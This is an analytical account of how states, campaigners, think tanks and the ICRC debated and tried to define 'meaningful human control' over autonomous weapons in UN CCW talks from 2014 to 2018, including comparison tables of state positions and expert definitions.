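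Israel avoided choosing an adjective. It noted that delegations were using "various phrases" for the appropriate degree of human involvement and argued that people would exercise judgment in any case, during research, development, programming, testing, review and approval, and finally in the decision to use the weapon. The weapon itself would decide nothing and would "operate as designed and programmed by humans". The United States also preferred to talk about judgment across a weapon's whole life.

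Israel was right that using an autonomous weapon does not relieve anyone of responsibility, and Article 36 agreed. They disagreed about when a person must exercise judgment. Article 36 wanted someone to judge the circumstances of each attack, which a programmer cannot know in advance.

In practice, Israel and Article 36 were somewhat closer than this suggests. At the 2014 meeting, Israel had said that humans could restrict a system to a specific territory, certain targets or certain tasks, and could program it to wait for human input when the situation was unclear. Article 36 had discussed similar limits in its analysis of the sensor-fused shell. But Israel wanted to assess each system case by case, whereas Article 36 wanted a general rule.

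Britain's statements had changed somewhat since 2014. It said that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist and might never exist. It also gave a fairly concrete account of how its armed forces control attacks, setting out ten questions that its targeting staff work through to validate a target. Britain said that answering them depended fundamentally on human judgment and was beyond any technology then foreseeable. It added that a few of its defensive systems could operate automatically, though with "always a person involved in setting the parameters". Article 36 had rejected this same standard two years earlier, arguing that every conceivable weapon would meet it.

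Poland and Ireland defended the phrase. According to Wareham, Poland was the first delegation at the meeting to shorten it to "MHC". Poland proposed it as a starting point for national strategies and later called the concept a useful framework for discussion "without any prejudice to the final result". Ireland described it as "critical" to the debate because autonomous weapons raised fundamental questions about the human role in lethal decisions. Neither state claimed that the meaning was already clear, but both thought the phrase pointed to the right problem. That is a reasonable answer to France but only a partial answer to India.

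Other states were positive but said little about the wording. The Netherlands put meaningful human control first among three topics for a future expert group. Germany did not rely on the phrase, but said it would not accept an autonomous system alone deciding over life and death "without any possibility for a human intervention", and therefore ruled out developing or acquiring such weapons. This was a weaker requirement than Article 36's, since a person may be able to intervene but lack the time or information to do it well.

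Wareham argued that requiring meaningful human control "simply mirrors" the call for a ban, since one is a positive obligation and the other a negative one, but "the result is the same". Few governments made that connection. Croatia came close when it said that prohibiting weapons that lack meaningful human control should not be unthinkable. Only three states (Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine) newly declared support for a ban that week, and none of them was among the 19 that Wareham listed as interested in the phrase. Poland's proviso about the final result shows how a state could adopt the concept without supporting a ban.

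### The charge of vagueness

France, India and Pakistan all complained that the phrase was unclear. The complaint deserves serious attention because a government that accepts a legal requirement needs to know what it would have to give up, and "meaningful" does not settle this. Two states could sign a treaty containing the word, one believing that it outlaws every weapon that selects its own targets and the other believing that careful design and testing are enough control. They would disagree about most of the weapons in question, and may discover this only when one of them fields a weapon that the other thinks is banned.

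States also worried, for opposite reasons, that "meaningful" was open to interpretation. A cautious military power could fear that campaigners, who already treated the phrase as equivalent to a ban, would later insist on their reading. Pakistan could fear that governments would declare their control meaningful and carry on as before.

Article 36 replied at the CCW's annual meeting on 13 November 2015. In its *Remarks prepared for the CCW debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015), it said it was "a bit surprised" that some states called the concept vague or narrow when they had also said their weapons would always be under human control. It argued that, to be believed, these states should be able to explain how they ensured that control and how much of it they required. It added that once enough states had done so, their explanations would help define the limits of acceptable autonomy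 and begin to outline a treaty.

Several states, including some with very advanced armed forces, had said individually that they did not intend to develop these weapons or would always keep control. Article 36 then asked why they could not make that promise together. It had heard no argument against a multilateral commitment.

The reply works well against some critics. It named no governments, but France fits the description because it told the April meeting that it relied entirely on humans for decisions to fire. A state cannot reasonably say that it always does something and also that nobody knows what that thing is. Britain's 2013 promise has the same weakness, although its ten questions at least began to explain what it meant.

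The argument is weaker against India. India had asked about the concept's purpose, and Wareham's notes on the 2014 and 2015 meetings record no Indian promise that could be used against it. Pakistan had not offered human control as a reassurance either.

Describing a practice also does not set a minimum standard. If Britain explained in detail how its staff check a target before an air strike, that would show one sufficient way of keeping control, but not which of the ten questions an army could skip while still keeping meaningful control. States would still have to negotiate that threshold. This limits Article 36's reply but does not refute it, because Article 36 claimed only that the explanations would help.

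Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave a fuller answer in Geneva the following April. He argued that critics of the word "meaningful" had missed the point, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states defined the human control they had in mind. The word was there mainly to show that a definition was still to come, he said. He suspected that some of the hostility came from diplomats' unease about a phrase that no state had invented.

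Moyes nevertheless thought "meaningful" was the better word. He wrote that "appropriate" depends on context and that "effective" and "sufficient" refer to an outcome, while "meaningful" is general and suggests human meaning instead of something technical or bureaucratic. His point about context is not very convincing, because in the same paper he accepted that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land. The control that a weapon needs therefore depends on context whichever adjective is used.

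He was more convincing when he said that vagueness alone should not disqualify a standard. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders must already judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive" and whether a precaution is "feasible", and neither word is defined numerically. But it is clear what those words apply to. Delegations in 2015 had not agreed whether the control was to be over a weapon, a decision or an attack, so "control" and its object needed defining as much as "meaningful" did.

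### April 2016: a Dutch policy and a Swiss alternative

The November 2015 meeting extended the talks on the same terms, except that the next meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations" for the Review Conference at the end of 2016 (Reaching Critical Will, 2015). In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2016) counted 94 countries at that meeting, held from 11 to 15 April 2016, including 82 of the CCW's 123 parties. Biontino, chairing again, said at the opening that views were converging on the idea that nobody should delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention", which was close to Germany's position the year before.

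The Netherlands announced a new national policy at the meeting. It adopted the campaigners' phrase as its standard and did not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control. It could not support a moratorium, which the campaigners thought followed from that standard, but it promised to review the policy in five years.

The policy committed the Dutch to less than Article 36 wanted. It applied only to deployment, so it did not prohibit developing such a weapon. The required control was a property of the weapon system, not of each attack. The Netherlands also considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, and proposed including meaningful human control in a guide to best practices for weapons reviews, the legal checks that states carry out on new weapons.

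The promised review suggests one answer to the question Article 36 had asked in November. A government can adopt a standard as policy because it is free to revisit the policy when the technology changes, which would be much harder under a treaty.

Switzerland tried to avoid the word "control". Its working paper, *Towards a "compliance-based" approach to LAWS*, proposed that states look instead at the tasks in the use of force that the law of armed conflict governs, especially those in the targeting cycle, such as determining whether something is a military objective. The Swiss working definition covered weapons that can carry out these tasks "in partial or full replacement of a human". States would first ask which of these tasks a machine was taking over, and then whether its use could still comply with the law. The answer would determine how much human control the weapon needed, so states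 would not have to define the level beforehand with an adjective such as "meaningful". This approach gave the Swiss the "clearly identified goal" they had found lacking in 2015.

The definition was deliberately broad. It covered systems that only partly replaced a human, and Switzerland questioned whether the word "lethal" was necessary, since force may also be directed at property. Switzerland thought it was too early to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems, so the breadth of the definition did not imply a ban.

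Britain, by contrast, defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a machine "capable of understanding, interpreting and applying higher level intent and direction", which could decide to take or abort an action without human oversight. Nobody was close to building such a machine. The definition excluded highly automated weapons already in service, and Britain thought the discussion should exclude them too. Britain also said it was too soon to ban something that states could not define.

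The Swiss proposal appealed to governments that had little else in common. New Zealand endorsed compliance-based approaches while insisting that states retain human control over the critical functions, whether they called it meaningful, appropriate or effective. Canada saw "value and utility" in the idea. Even Russia, which declined to offer its own definition, found Switzerland's interesting. The proposal probably owed much of its appeal to the fact that it rested on existing law and did not require states to accept a new principle.

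It is also the approach's weak point if Moyes was right about the law. In his paper for the same meeting, he argued that autonomy could change the test a weapon has to pass. If a machine can range over a wider area for longer, armies may begin to describe everything it does there as one attack, and a single legal judgment at the start would then have to cover events nobody could foresee in detail. The weapon would still comply with the law, but only because "attack" had come to cover more. Moyes wanted states to recognise a requirement of meaningful control partly to prevent this. In 2016 this was a prediction, and he offered no example of armies using the term this way.

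Some states kept using the phrase as Norway had in 2014. Poland preferred to define autonomous weapons "in terms of meaningful human control", and Japan said that such a weapon would identify a target and decide to attack without that control. Pakistan had softened its position a little. It observed that the term had "gained some traction" and provided a way to approach the subject, but it did not think the term answered the technological, legal and moral questions. India refused to give a definition and called the proposed ones "self-serving", because it thought they were designed either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them.

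### "Appropriate human involvement"

States did not have to reconcile these differences as long as the only result was a chair's report. In 2016 Biontino needed a text that every delegation would accept. He held three rounds of off-the-record consultations, totaling more than four hours, and went through three drafts before states agreed to a fourth on the last afternoon. Wareham spoke in the first round and asked delegations to keep clear language on human control.

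In the recommendations, states said that views on "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, and the question of delegating that use, were of "critical importance". In his closing remarks, Biontino presented the wording as a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and the American standard of appropriate human judgment. Wareham called the wording awkward.

This was the first time in the talks that states had agreed on substitute wording, and the compromise was uneven. It dropped "meaningful" and "control", the two words in the campaigners' phrase that expressed a demand, but kept "appropriate" from the American formula. Both formulas already included "human". "Involvement" was new to both, although Israel had used it in 2015 as a general label for all the competing phrases, and Article 36 had listed "human involvement" in 2014 among the terms for similar ideas.

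The change could weaken the requirement. Under the 2016 wording, a government could argue that pressing the fire button whenever the light came on, as in Article 36's example, was appropriate involvement for that kind of weapon.

The sentence was even weaker than its key phrase, because states had agreed only that *views on* human involvement were important, not that humans must be involved. A government could accept that while holding any view, or none, which helps explain why states accepted the text. China said it was not satisfied but could live with the recommendations. Cuba, which wanted a ban, accepted them as a compromise, and Russia stressed that they were informal and would not prejudge the Review Conference.

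In exchange, supporters of further talks got a recommendation that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a formal expert group, and the conference established one that December. The human role stayed on the agenda, though without the supporters' preferred name for it. The table shows the main participants' positions over the three meetings, as Wareham recorded them.

| State | On the phrase | On a ban or the next step |
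|---|---|---|
| France | "Too vague"; preferred to discuss autonomy and predictability | Premature to discuss a preventive ban |
| India | Doubted its meaning and purpose | More talks; cautious in 2015 about a formal group |
| Pakistan | Vague; an approach but no answer | Ban through a new protocol |
| China | Acknowledged support, but silence is not consent | No settled position; asked what the drawbacks of a ban would be |
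| Switzerland | Adjectives mean nothing by themselves; proposed compliance with the law as the test | Premature to ban |
| Poland | Useful framework; later a basis for defining the weapons | Left the outcome open |
| Ireland | "Critical" to the debate | Kept a ban under consideration |
| Norway | Used it in 2014 to define the weapons | Raised legal and ethical concerns |
| Netherlands | Adopted it in 2016 as a condition for deployment | No moratorium; policy review in five years |
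| Germany | Human control indispensable; insisted on the possibility of intervention | Ruled out the weapons for itself; favoured transparency measures |
| UK | Committed to it in 2014; later stressed human judgment and preset parameters | Opposed a pre-emptive ban |
| Israel | Human judgment enters through design, programming and the decision to use | Opposed a ban; wanted a "step-by-step approach" |

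## The expert studies that gave the phrase content

While delegations complained that "meaningful human control" was vague, several groups of researchers tried to work out what an armed force would have to do to exercise it. Almost all of them wanted the person responsible for a strike to understand what the weapon was likely to do. They disagreed about what that person should control and whether weapons already in service set the standard. Governments or foundations with an interest in the debate paid for much of this work. It is hard to show that any state took its wording from the research.

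### UNIDIR and the object of control

The Netherlands and Switzerland funded UNIDIR's 2014 paper. It names 15 participants in an expert meeting UNIDIR held on the subject in May 2014. Richard Moyes of Article 36 was one of them, so the paper was not entirely an outsider's assessment. It does not mention a presentation to delegates.

Whether a weapon passes depends on the answer to UNIDIR's question about what humans must control (the weapon, its critical functions or each attack). Suppose an army's drone circles for hours and strikes vehicles that match a target profile, and its crew can recall it at any moment. The army controls the weapon but not its critical functions, because software picks the vehicles. By the sixth strike, it may not control the attack either if nobody has looked at the area since the first. Article 36's sensor-fused shell gives the opposite result, since a commander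 may control the attack quite well without any control over the shell after launch.

Armed forces use "control" to cover gathering intelligence, identifying the target, weighing civilian harm and deciding to attack. UNIDIR asked whether people had to be in control at every stage, but left the question open.

The UNIDIR study then listed eight parameters that affect control. They include limits on space and time, how well the operator understands the weapon, whether it stays in one place or moves, whether it is meant for objects or people, and how outsiders could verify that a state was following the rules. On predictability, the study distinguished a weapon's actions from their results. A weapon may do exactly what its programmers expect and still have unexpected results because of what happens to be in the area where it is used.

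Another parameter was the standard of compliance. Soldiers must always obey the law, and some who break it are punished. No machine works perfectly, so a state that fields an autonomous weapon knows in advance that some of its strikes will go wrong. UNIDIR asked whether that was acceptable, and what could replace punishment when the weapon is an object. It set no threshold for any of the eight parameters, so the list is more useful for questioning a government than for judging a weapon.

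The paper also examined two rival approaches. One would judge a weapon only by whether it predictably complies with the law of armed conflict. Testers could in theory measure compliance before deployment and compare it with human performance. But test conditions may not resemble the battlefield, and programmers would have to replace legal judgments with data that a computer can read. UNIDIR gave the example of an algorithm that classes all males between 15 and 45 as combatants. The other would require that a human intended each death. This requirement expresses a widely shared moral feeling but leaves unclear whose intention counts, since a designer, a programmer and a commander may all have had one.

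Switzerland's "compliance-based" proposal of 2016 resembles the first of these rivals, and Switzerland had helped fund the paper. This is weak evidence that the paper influenced the proposal, because according to UNIDIR, participants had already raised the idea at the May 2014 meeting.

UNIDIR thought that states might not need to define "meaningful human control" before making it law. Treaties already prohibit weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" or have "indiscriminate effects" without defining either term. But UNIDIR also said that a norm would need a shared understanding of how control works in practice, which states did not have in 2014. Eklund later compared the various definitions in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* and concluded that the concept was still too undefined to base any regulation on.

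### Three components from weapons already in use

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, were more worried about the missing definition. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they wrote that without one the phrase might be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" or, worse, might lead states into bad policy. The MacArthur Foundation supported their project.

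The expert studies started from how people control weapons now. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, knows the target only through sensors and processors, and relies on a computer to guide the missile. On a planned strike against a fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen the target long before the pilot takes off. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, switching them on and watching them so they can switch them off if needed.

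Horowitz and Scharre judged that humans had meaningful control in all these cases, and drew three components from them:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

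The first two components are close to Article 36's 2013 list. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's word "adequate" to stricter alternatives, and considered information adequate if it lets someone judge whether the attack is lawful. Article 36 had asked for more information than that. It had also made accountability a requirement in itself, whereas Horowitz and Scharre expected accountability to follow if the other conditions held.

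Testing and training were not on the 2013 list. They address the danger, greater with autonomous weapons, that a single fault could send a weapon against many wrong targets before anyone reacts. The primer cites the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War and killed their pilots. It also lists the safeguards in the US directive of 2012, which already required realistic testing and trained operators, so on these points the researchers were following a government's policy.

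Horowitz and Scharre objected mainly to definitions that no army could ever have met. In May 2014 ICRAC, a campaign group of academics, had proposed minimum standards that required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If meaningful control by this standard has hardly ever existed in war, its absence doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier ones. In a shorter version published by Just Security, *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, they argued more strongly that a definition that excludes decades of uncontroversial weapons "undoubtedly misses the essence" of what is new.

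This is a good argument against ICRAC's wording, particularly the word "full". It is weaker against Article 36, which had asked governments to explain how they controlled the weapons they already had. Long use does not prove that a weapon is under adequate control. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them.

The primer's examples also conveniently leave out the weapons already in service that most resemble the disputed ones. UNIDIR, citing Scharre himself, had mentioned the Harpy, which patrols a wide area, and a sea mine that releases a torpedo. Both move towards targets that no human has specifically approved. If Horowitz and Scharre had included the Harpy, they would have had to say either that its users have meaningful control or that an existing weapon fails the test. They assumed that control was adequate in every example and then described what the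 examples had in common, so their method could not reveal a weapon under poor control.

The primer also raises, but does not settle, the question of which level of human control matters. A senior officer who approves the rules of engagement, a commander who orders one attack and an engineer who designs the weapon all exercise some control. The primer's three components could therefore fit a weapon that makes many attacks after one well-informed decision to launch it, which Article 36 wanted to rule out.

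A CNAS speaker presented the three components to delegates on 15 April 2015, during the second informal meeting. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) presents them as a description of control over today's weapons, and takes no position on whether the concept is useful or whether the CCW should adopt it. This neutrality made it easy for sceptical governments to listen to the list, but gave them no reason to write it into a text. In April 2018, Scharre spoke on human judgment at an event organised by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018).

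### Two premises and four elements

By April 2016 Article 36 had its own, more detailed account. Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, was a briefing paper for delegates to the third informal meeting. Moyes wrote it with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, on a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised a 2015 open letter by artificial intelligence researchers calling for a ban. Moyes also prepared a companion paper for Article 36 as background to his remarks at the meeting.

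Both papers argue from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second, taken from Article 36's fire-button example, is that pressing a button without understanding the situation is not real control. Together they imply that there must be some human control and that it must be substantive. The premises are modest enough that even critics of the phrase could accept them, but too modest to establish how much control is enough.

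Moyes's companion paper breaks control down into four elements:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** Users can expect certain responses from the weapon, it seldom fails and does so safely, and the people who actually use it can understand how it works.
- **Accurate information.** The user knows what outcome the commander wants, how the weapon functions and what is in the area.
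- **Timely human judgment and action, with a potential for timely intervention.** Someone starts the attack while the information is still accurate, and can stop a weapon that operates for a long time.
- **Accountability.** This extends beyond the commander to the people who make and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

The elements depend on each other, much as the target profile, search area and time window did in Article 36's analysis of the shell. The companion paper adds that time also matters because the commander's intention may change while the weapon is still carrying out the old one.

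Roff and Moyes placed these elements in three layers: before the fighting, when engineers design weapons and armies train their users; during it, when commanders decide on attacks; and afterwards, when courts or superiors hold people responsible. They discussed several ways of assigning responsibility. Roff had suggested treating near-term autonomous weapons somewhat like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal properly can be guilty of neglecting a duty, even without having chosen everything the animal did.

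They were much firmer than CNAS about what humans must control. They argued that good design and broad orders from headquarters contribute to control but cannot replace a judgment at the tactical level, where commanders decide on particular attacks. They based this on Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, which addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, so a weapon may not go from one attack to the next until a human has made a new legal judgment and ordered it to proceed.

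Moyes admitted that neither the law nor his four elements establish where one attack ends. If a weapon is sent against a group of vehicles and the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less and less about the surroundings of each, and at some point a single judgment no longer covers them all. Roff and Moyes expected states to settle such thresholds politically.

The requirement for intervention also has a weakness. In the joint paper, "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and "another system" may intervene instead of a human when a weapon is too fast for people. An automatic cut-off may well be a sensible safety device, but it is hard to see how it gives a person control over an attack unless someone set its limits with the circumstances of that attack in mind.

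A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog called a list very similar to this one conscientious and important, but argued that human cognitive limits, the way algorithms reach their results and the speed at which they act might prevent meaningful control. For campaigners, this is an argument for a ban. It is also a warning that a state could meet each element on paper, with a manual, a display and a named officer, and still have little control in practice.

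The four main lists compare as follows.

| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | CNAS, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate, including why an object is a target | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to judge lawfulness | Accurate, on aim, weapon and context |
| Human decision | Positive action to start the attack | Active thought, with time to deliberate | Informed and conscious | Timely judgment and action |
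| Stopping an attack | Not on the list | Rapid means of suspending it | Rejected as a general requirement | Potential for timely intervention |
| Technology and training | Not on the list | Not on the list | Tested weapon, trained operators | Predictable, reliable and transparent weapon |
| Accountability | Separate requirement | Not on the list | Expected result of the other conditions | Separate requirement |

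None of this detail reached the recommendations that states agreed that week, which spoke only of "appropriate human involvement".

### "Control" in existing law

In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a 16-page memorandum, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic tried to show that a legal duty of control would be less novel than it sounded. Human Rights Watch (2016) released the memorandum to delegates for the April meeting. It calls for a ban and names no outside funder.

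Its oldest precedent is a 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, which allowed states to lay unanchored contact mines only if these became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The 1997 landmine ban prohibits mines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there. A Claymore mine is therefore lawful under the treaty when a soldier triggers it, but not when a tripwire does. A third example is the UN General Assembly's 80 to 3 vote in 1969 to condemn the use of chemical and biological weapons, partly because their effects are "often uncontrollable and unpredictable".

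The landmine example is the most useful for autonomous weapons, because the law distinguishes between mines by whether a person makes the decision at the moment of the explosion. With a biological weapon, a person chooses the moment and the first target but loses control over what happens afterwards. The precedents show that states have objected to several kinds of uncontrolled weapon, but they do not provide a single definition of "control" that a new treaty could use.

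The memorandum then turns to the law on responsibility. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for unlawful acts by the contra rebels in Nicaragua. Nicaragua alleged that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels and even selected their targets. The court held that this was not enough, because responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the court confirmed that a state must control the specific operation, not just the group's actions overall. Criminal law applies a similar test to commanders, who are responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they had the power to prevent or punish them.

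These cases support Article 36 on what must be controlled, since the court also looked at particular operations rather than a general relationship. But they also show how a control test can protect the powerful. In the Nicaragua case, the court found that the United States lacked effective control and so was not responsible for the rebels' acts. Under the same logic, a commander might escape liability by choosing an autonomous weapon that nobody could control.

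Human Rights Watch and IHRC avoided this by treating control as a duty. Under their proposal, using a weapon without meaningful control would be a crime, whether or not the weapon did anything unlawful. They modelled this duty on environmental law, particularly the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control" pollution of the sea. The comparison is helpful but loose, because a state can meet that obligation through legislation and monitoring, without anyone judging each discharge as a commander must judge each attack.

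One text in the memorandum did use the campaigners' phrase. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's human rights charter, declared that machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". This official interpretation of the right to life came from outside the CCW. It adopted Article 36's phrase but, unlike Article 36, did not specify control over individual attacks.

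### Control by design and control in use

Germany's Federal Foreign Office funded the next large effort, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), which began work in March 2017 to advise the CCW's new expert group. The German research institute SWP and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University organised the panel, whose members came from engineering, law, ethics, political science and military analysis. In its *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), the panel described itself as independent and said its findings were not German positions.

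That report recommended that regulators consider how to implement human control "by design". It also described a problem missing from the earlier lists. Commanders need a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy who learns how it responds can deceive it. Making a weapon easier to control may therefore make it easier to deceive, which gives armed forces a practical reason to resist too much transparency.

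Ian McLeod, Marcel Dickow and Anja Dahlmann presented the panel's third report to delegates at a side event on 9 April 2018. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), Dickow distinguished control by design (technical features that make human control possible) from control in use (procedures that people follow). Both must enable the operator to understand the situation, including the state of the weapon, and to intervene.

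An abort switch, for example, is designed to let an operator intervene, but it achieves little if one operator has to watch 20 weapons at once, which is a failure of control in use. A well-trained operator can't exercise much control through a display that shows only a flashing light. Israel had said that human judgment enters through design and programming. Under the panel's distinction, that judgment contributes to control but can't replace control at the time of use.

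Dahlmann described "boxed autonomy", the case with the least human involvement. People gather the information and set all the safeguards in advance, and the weapon then operates within them without anyone monitoring the situation. Article 36's artillery shell would be a simple example.

iPRAW made its best argument about what humans need to control in a 2019 statement to the expert group. It asked delegates to imagine two weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at the place they came from. Good design and continued supervision might be enough for the first. For the second, somebody would need to understand what is at that place, perhaps a battery in a field or one beside a hospital, and make a legal judgment before the weapon fires. Both weapons technically have the same critical functions, so looking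 only at functions would miss this difference. iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) therefore linked human decisions to the legal concept of an attack.

In the same statement, the panel disagreed, at least in its terminology, with Moyes, who had argued that a larger area and a longer duration make a weapon's use less predictable. iPRAW called predictability a technical feature and said that limits in space and time could reduce harm without making the system itself more predictable. UNIDIR's earlier distinction resolves most of this disagreement, because such limits do not change how the software responds to a bus but can make it much less likely that a bus is there.

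Germany provided both the panel's money and its diplomatic platform, and the German ambassador, Biontino, closed its 2018 event. The panel's researchers still criticised Germany. In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) wrote that if Germany wanted other countries to outlaw these weapons, it should first define "human control" for itself, for instance in a defence ministry strategy.

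iPRAW has a better claim to have affected the diplomats' vocabulary than the earlier groups, but the evidence is thin. The panel told the expert group in 2019 that "those and similar terms" had come up over the previous few days, without naming a delegation or quoting a text. Asaro, speaking for ICRAC, welcomed the distinction between design and use, but he represented campaigners and not a state. In August 2018 Britain had submitted a working paper on human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles", to quote the title in Reaching Critical Will's list. That covers similar ground, yet Israel and the United States had been talking about human judgment across a weapon's whole life since before the panel existed.

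Some of the researchers' ideas became widely shared. UNIDIR (2022) named three widely considered ways of limiting autonomous weapons in practice: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which people use it, and control through human-machine interaction during use. A study by SIPRI and the Red Cross (2020) had already set out concrete measures of control, and UNIDIR's 2014 paper had discussed limits on where a weapon operates and for how long.

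## The Red Cross: from critical functions to proposed rules

At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, the ICRC asked what "meaningful human control" meant. Seven years later it proposed binding rules that leave the phrase out. The ICRC is not a party to the CCW and cannot approve or block a text, but its proposals influence governments more than those of the campaigners or the research panels.

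### Why governments listen to the ICRC

The ICRC has a mandate to promote and strengthen humanitarian law, and it stays neutral in the wars where that law applies. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) says the organization appealed for a ban on chemical weapons in 1918 and later campaigned against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Doctors who treated the victims supplied much of the evidence against mines. In the debate on lasers, soldiers' concern about the risks to their own side was crucial.

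The ICRC has tried to keep military support for its work on autonomous weapons too. It invited military experts to its meetings and studied how armed forces limit the weapons they already have. In 2016 it told delegates that armies have their own reason to want human control, because a commander has to stay in charge of an operation. A defence ministry can accept that argument more easily than the charge that its weapons are immoral.

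Tucker wrote in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021) that the ICRC has a unique standing among governments. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had been sceptical of some campaigners' definitions, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably "take their cues from the ICRC". But the ICRC's standing has not been enough to get a treaty through the CCW.

### Critical functions

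The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011. From 26 to 28 March 2014, it hosted 13 independent experts and representatives of 21 states in Geneva. For that meeting, it defined an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. It later shortened the list to selecting and attacking, and counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection.

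The term "critical functions" changed what governments had to ask about a weapon. Britain's definition depended on how well a machine could understand a commander's intent, and France and Germany wanted a line between automated and autonomous systems. The ICRC's definition depends on which tasks a person has handed over, however simple or advanced the machine is. The ICRC explained in April 2015 that critical functions matter most because they are the most relevant to targeting decisions, and so to compliance with humanitarian law.

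The definition was deliberately broad. It covered weapons already in service so that states could study what made some of them acceptable, but it did not distinguish those from the rest. A ship's missile defence and a drone that hunts people in a city would both have autonomy in their critical functions.

A small change can also be enough to bring a weapon within the definition. Some border posts have "sentry guns" that automatically pick out people. As far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each use of force remotely, so these guns fell outside the definition. The ICRC warned that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could remove the need for that authorisation.

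### "Meaningful", "effective" or "necessary"

In *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement to the CCW meeting of May 2014, the ICRC put "meaningful human control" in quotation marks and listed it as a question for delegates. It asked whether the required level was the same in all circumstances and how anyone would implement it. Its own wording was only "some degree of control". It also asked whether armies needed autonomy in their weapons, since they might be able to do the same tasks by remote control. Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, described a "deep discomfort" with machines making life-and-death decisions, but the ICRC was not yet asking for new law and called only for thorough legal reviews of new weapons.

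By April 2016 the ICRC usually wrote "human control" without an adjective. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) reported broad agreement that people must keep control, but less clarity about what made control "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". It argued that control was legally necessary because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already presuppose a certain level of it. Article 36 wanted states to create an explicit duty of control, whereas the ICRC thought states could derive much of that duty from rules they had already accepted.

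The paper divides control into three stages: development, the decision to activate the weapon, and the period when the weapon selects and attacks targets. People clearly exercise control in the first two. The ICRC asked whether that could make up for little or no control in the third, the question on which Israel and Article 36 disagreed. It did not give a general answer, but thought much depended on how predictable the results were. Control in the first two stages might be enough for a stationary missile defence system with one task in simple surroundings, but might not be enough for a mobile weapon with several tasks that is active for a long time in a cluttered area.

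The ICRC was also more cautious than many campaigners about claiming that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap". It accepted that if a weapon was unpredictable, a programmer or commander could be hard to convict because they might lack the necessary knowledge or intent. But it thought there might be no gap as long as someone was responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon. Its case for human control therefore did not depend on such a gap.

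The ICRC saw three ways forward. States could strengthen their national reviews of new weapons, define the problematic weapons, or work out what human control the law and ethics require. It preferred the third option, combined with stronger reviews. At the expert group's first meeting in November 2017, the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* again said that "human control must be retained", without adding a qualifier such as "meaningful".

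The ICRC came closest to adopting Article 36's phrase in its April 2018 ethics report, which followed a round table with independent experts. The report treated "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" control as interchangeable and defined all three as enough control, of the right kind, for a person to make the decision to use force and bear moral responsibility for it. Elsewhere in the report, the ICRC itself referred to constraints that maintain "meaningful human control".

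The ICRC's reasons were now ethical as well as legal. It argued that how a person is killed matters, as well as whether the killing is lawful. If nobody has really decided on the killing, it argued, the process disregards the victim's dignity, even when the victim is a soldier. The ICRC wrote that there had to be a direct connection between someone's reasons for activating the weapon in those circumstances and the result. It was not enough that humans had developed, deployed and activated the weapon. This requirement largely answers the question the ICRC had left open in 2016, though it admitted that it did not know how close the connection had to be.

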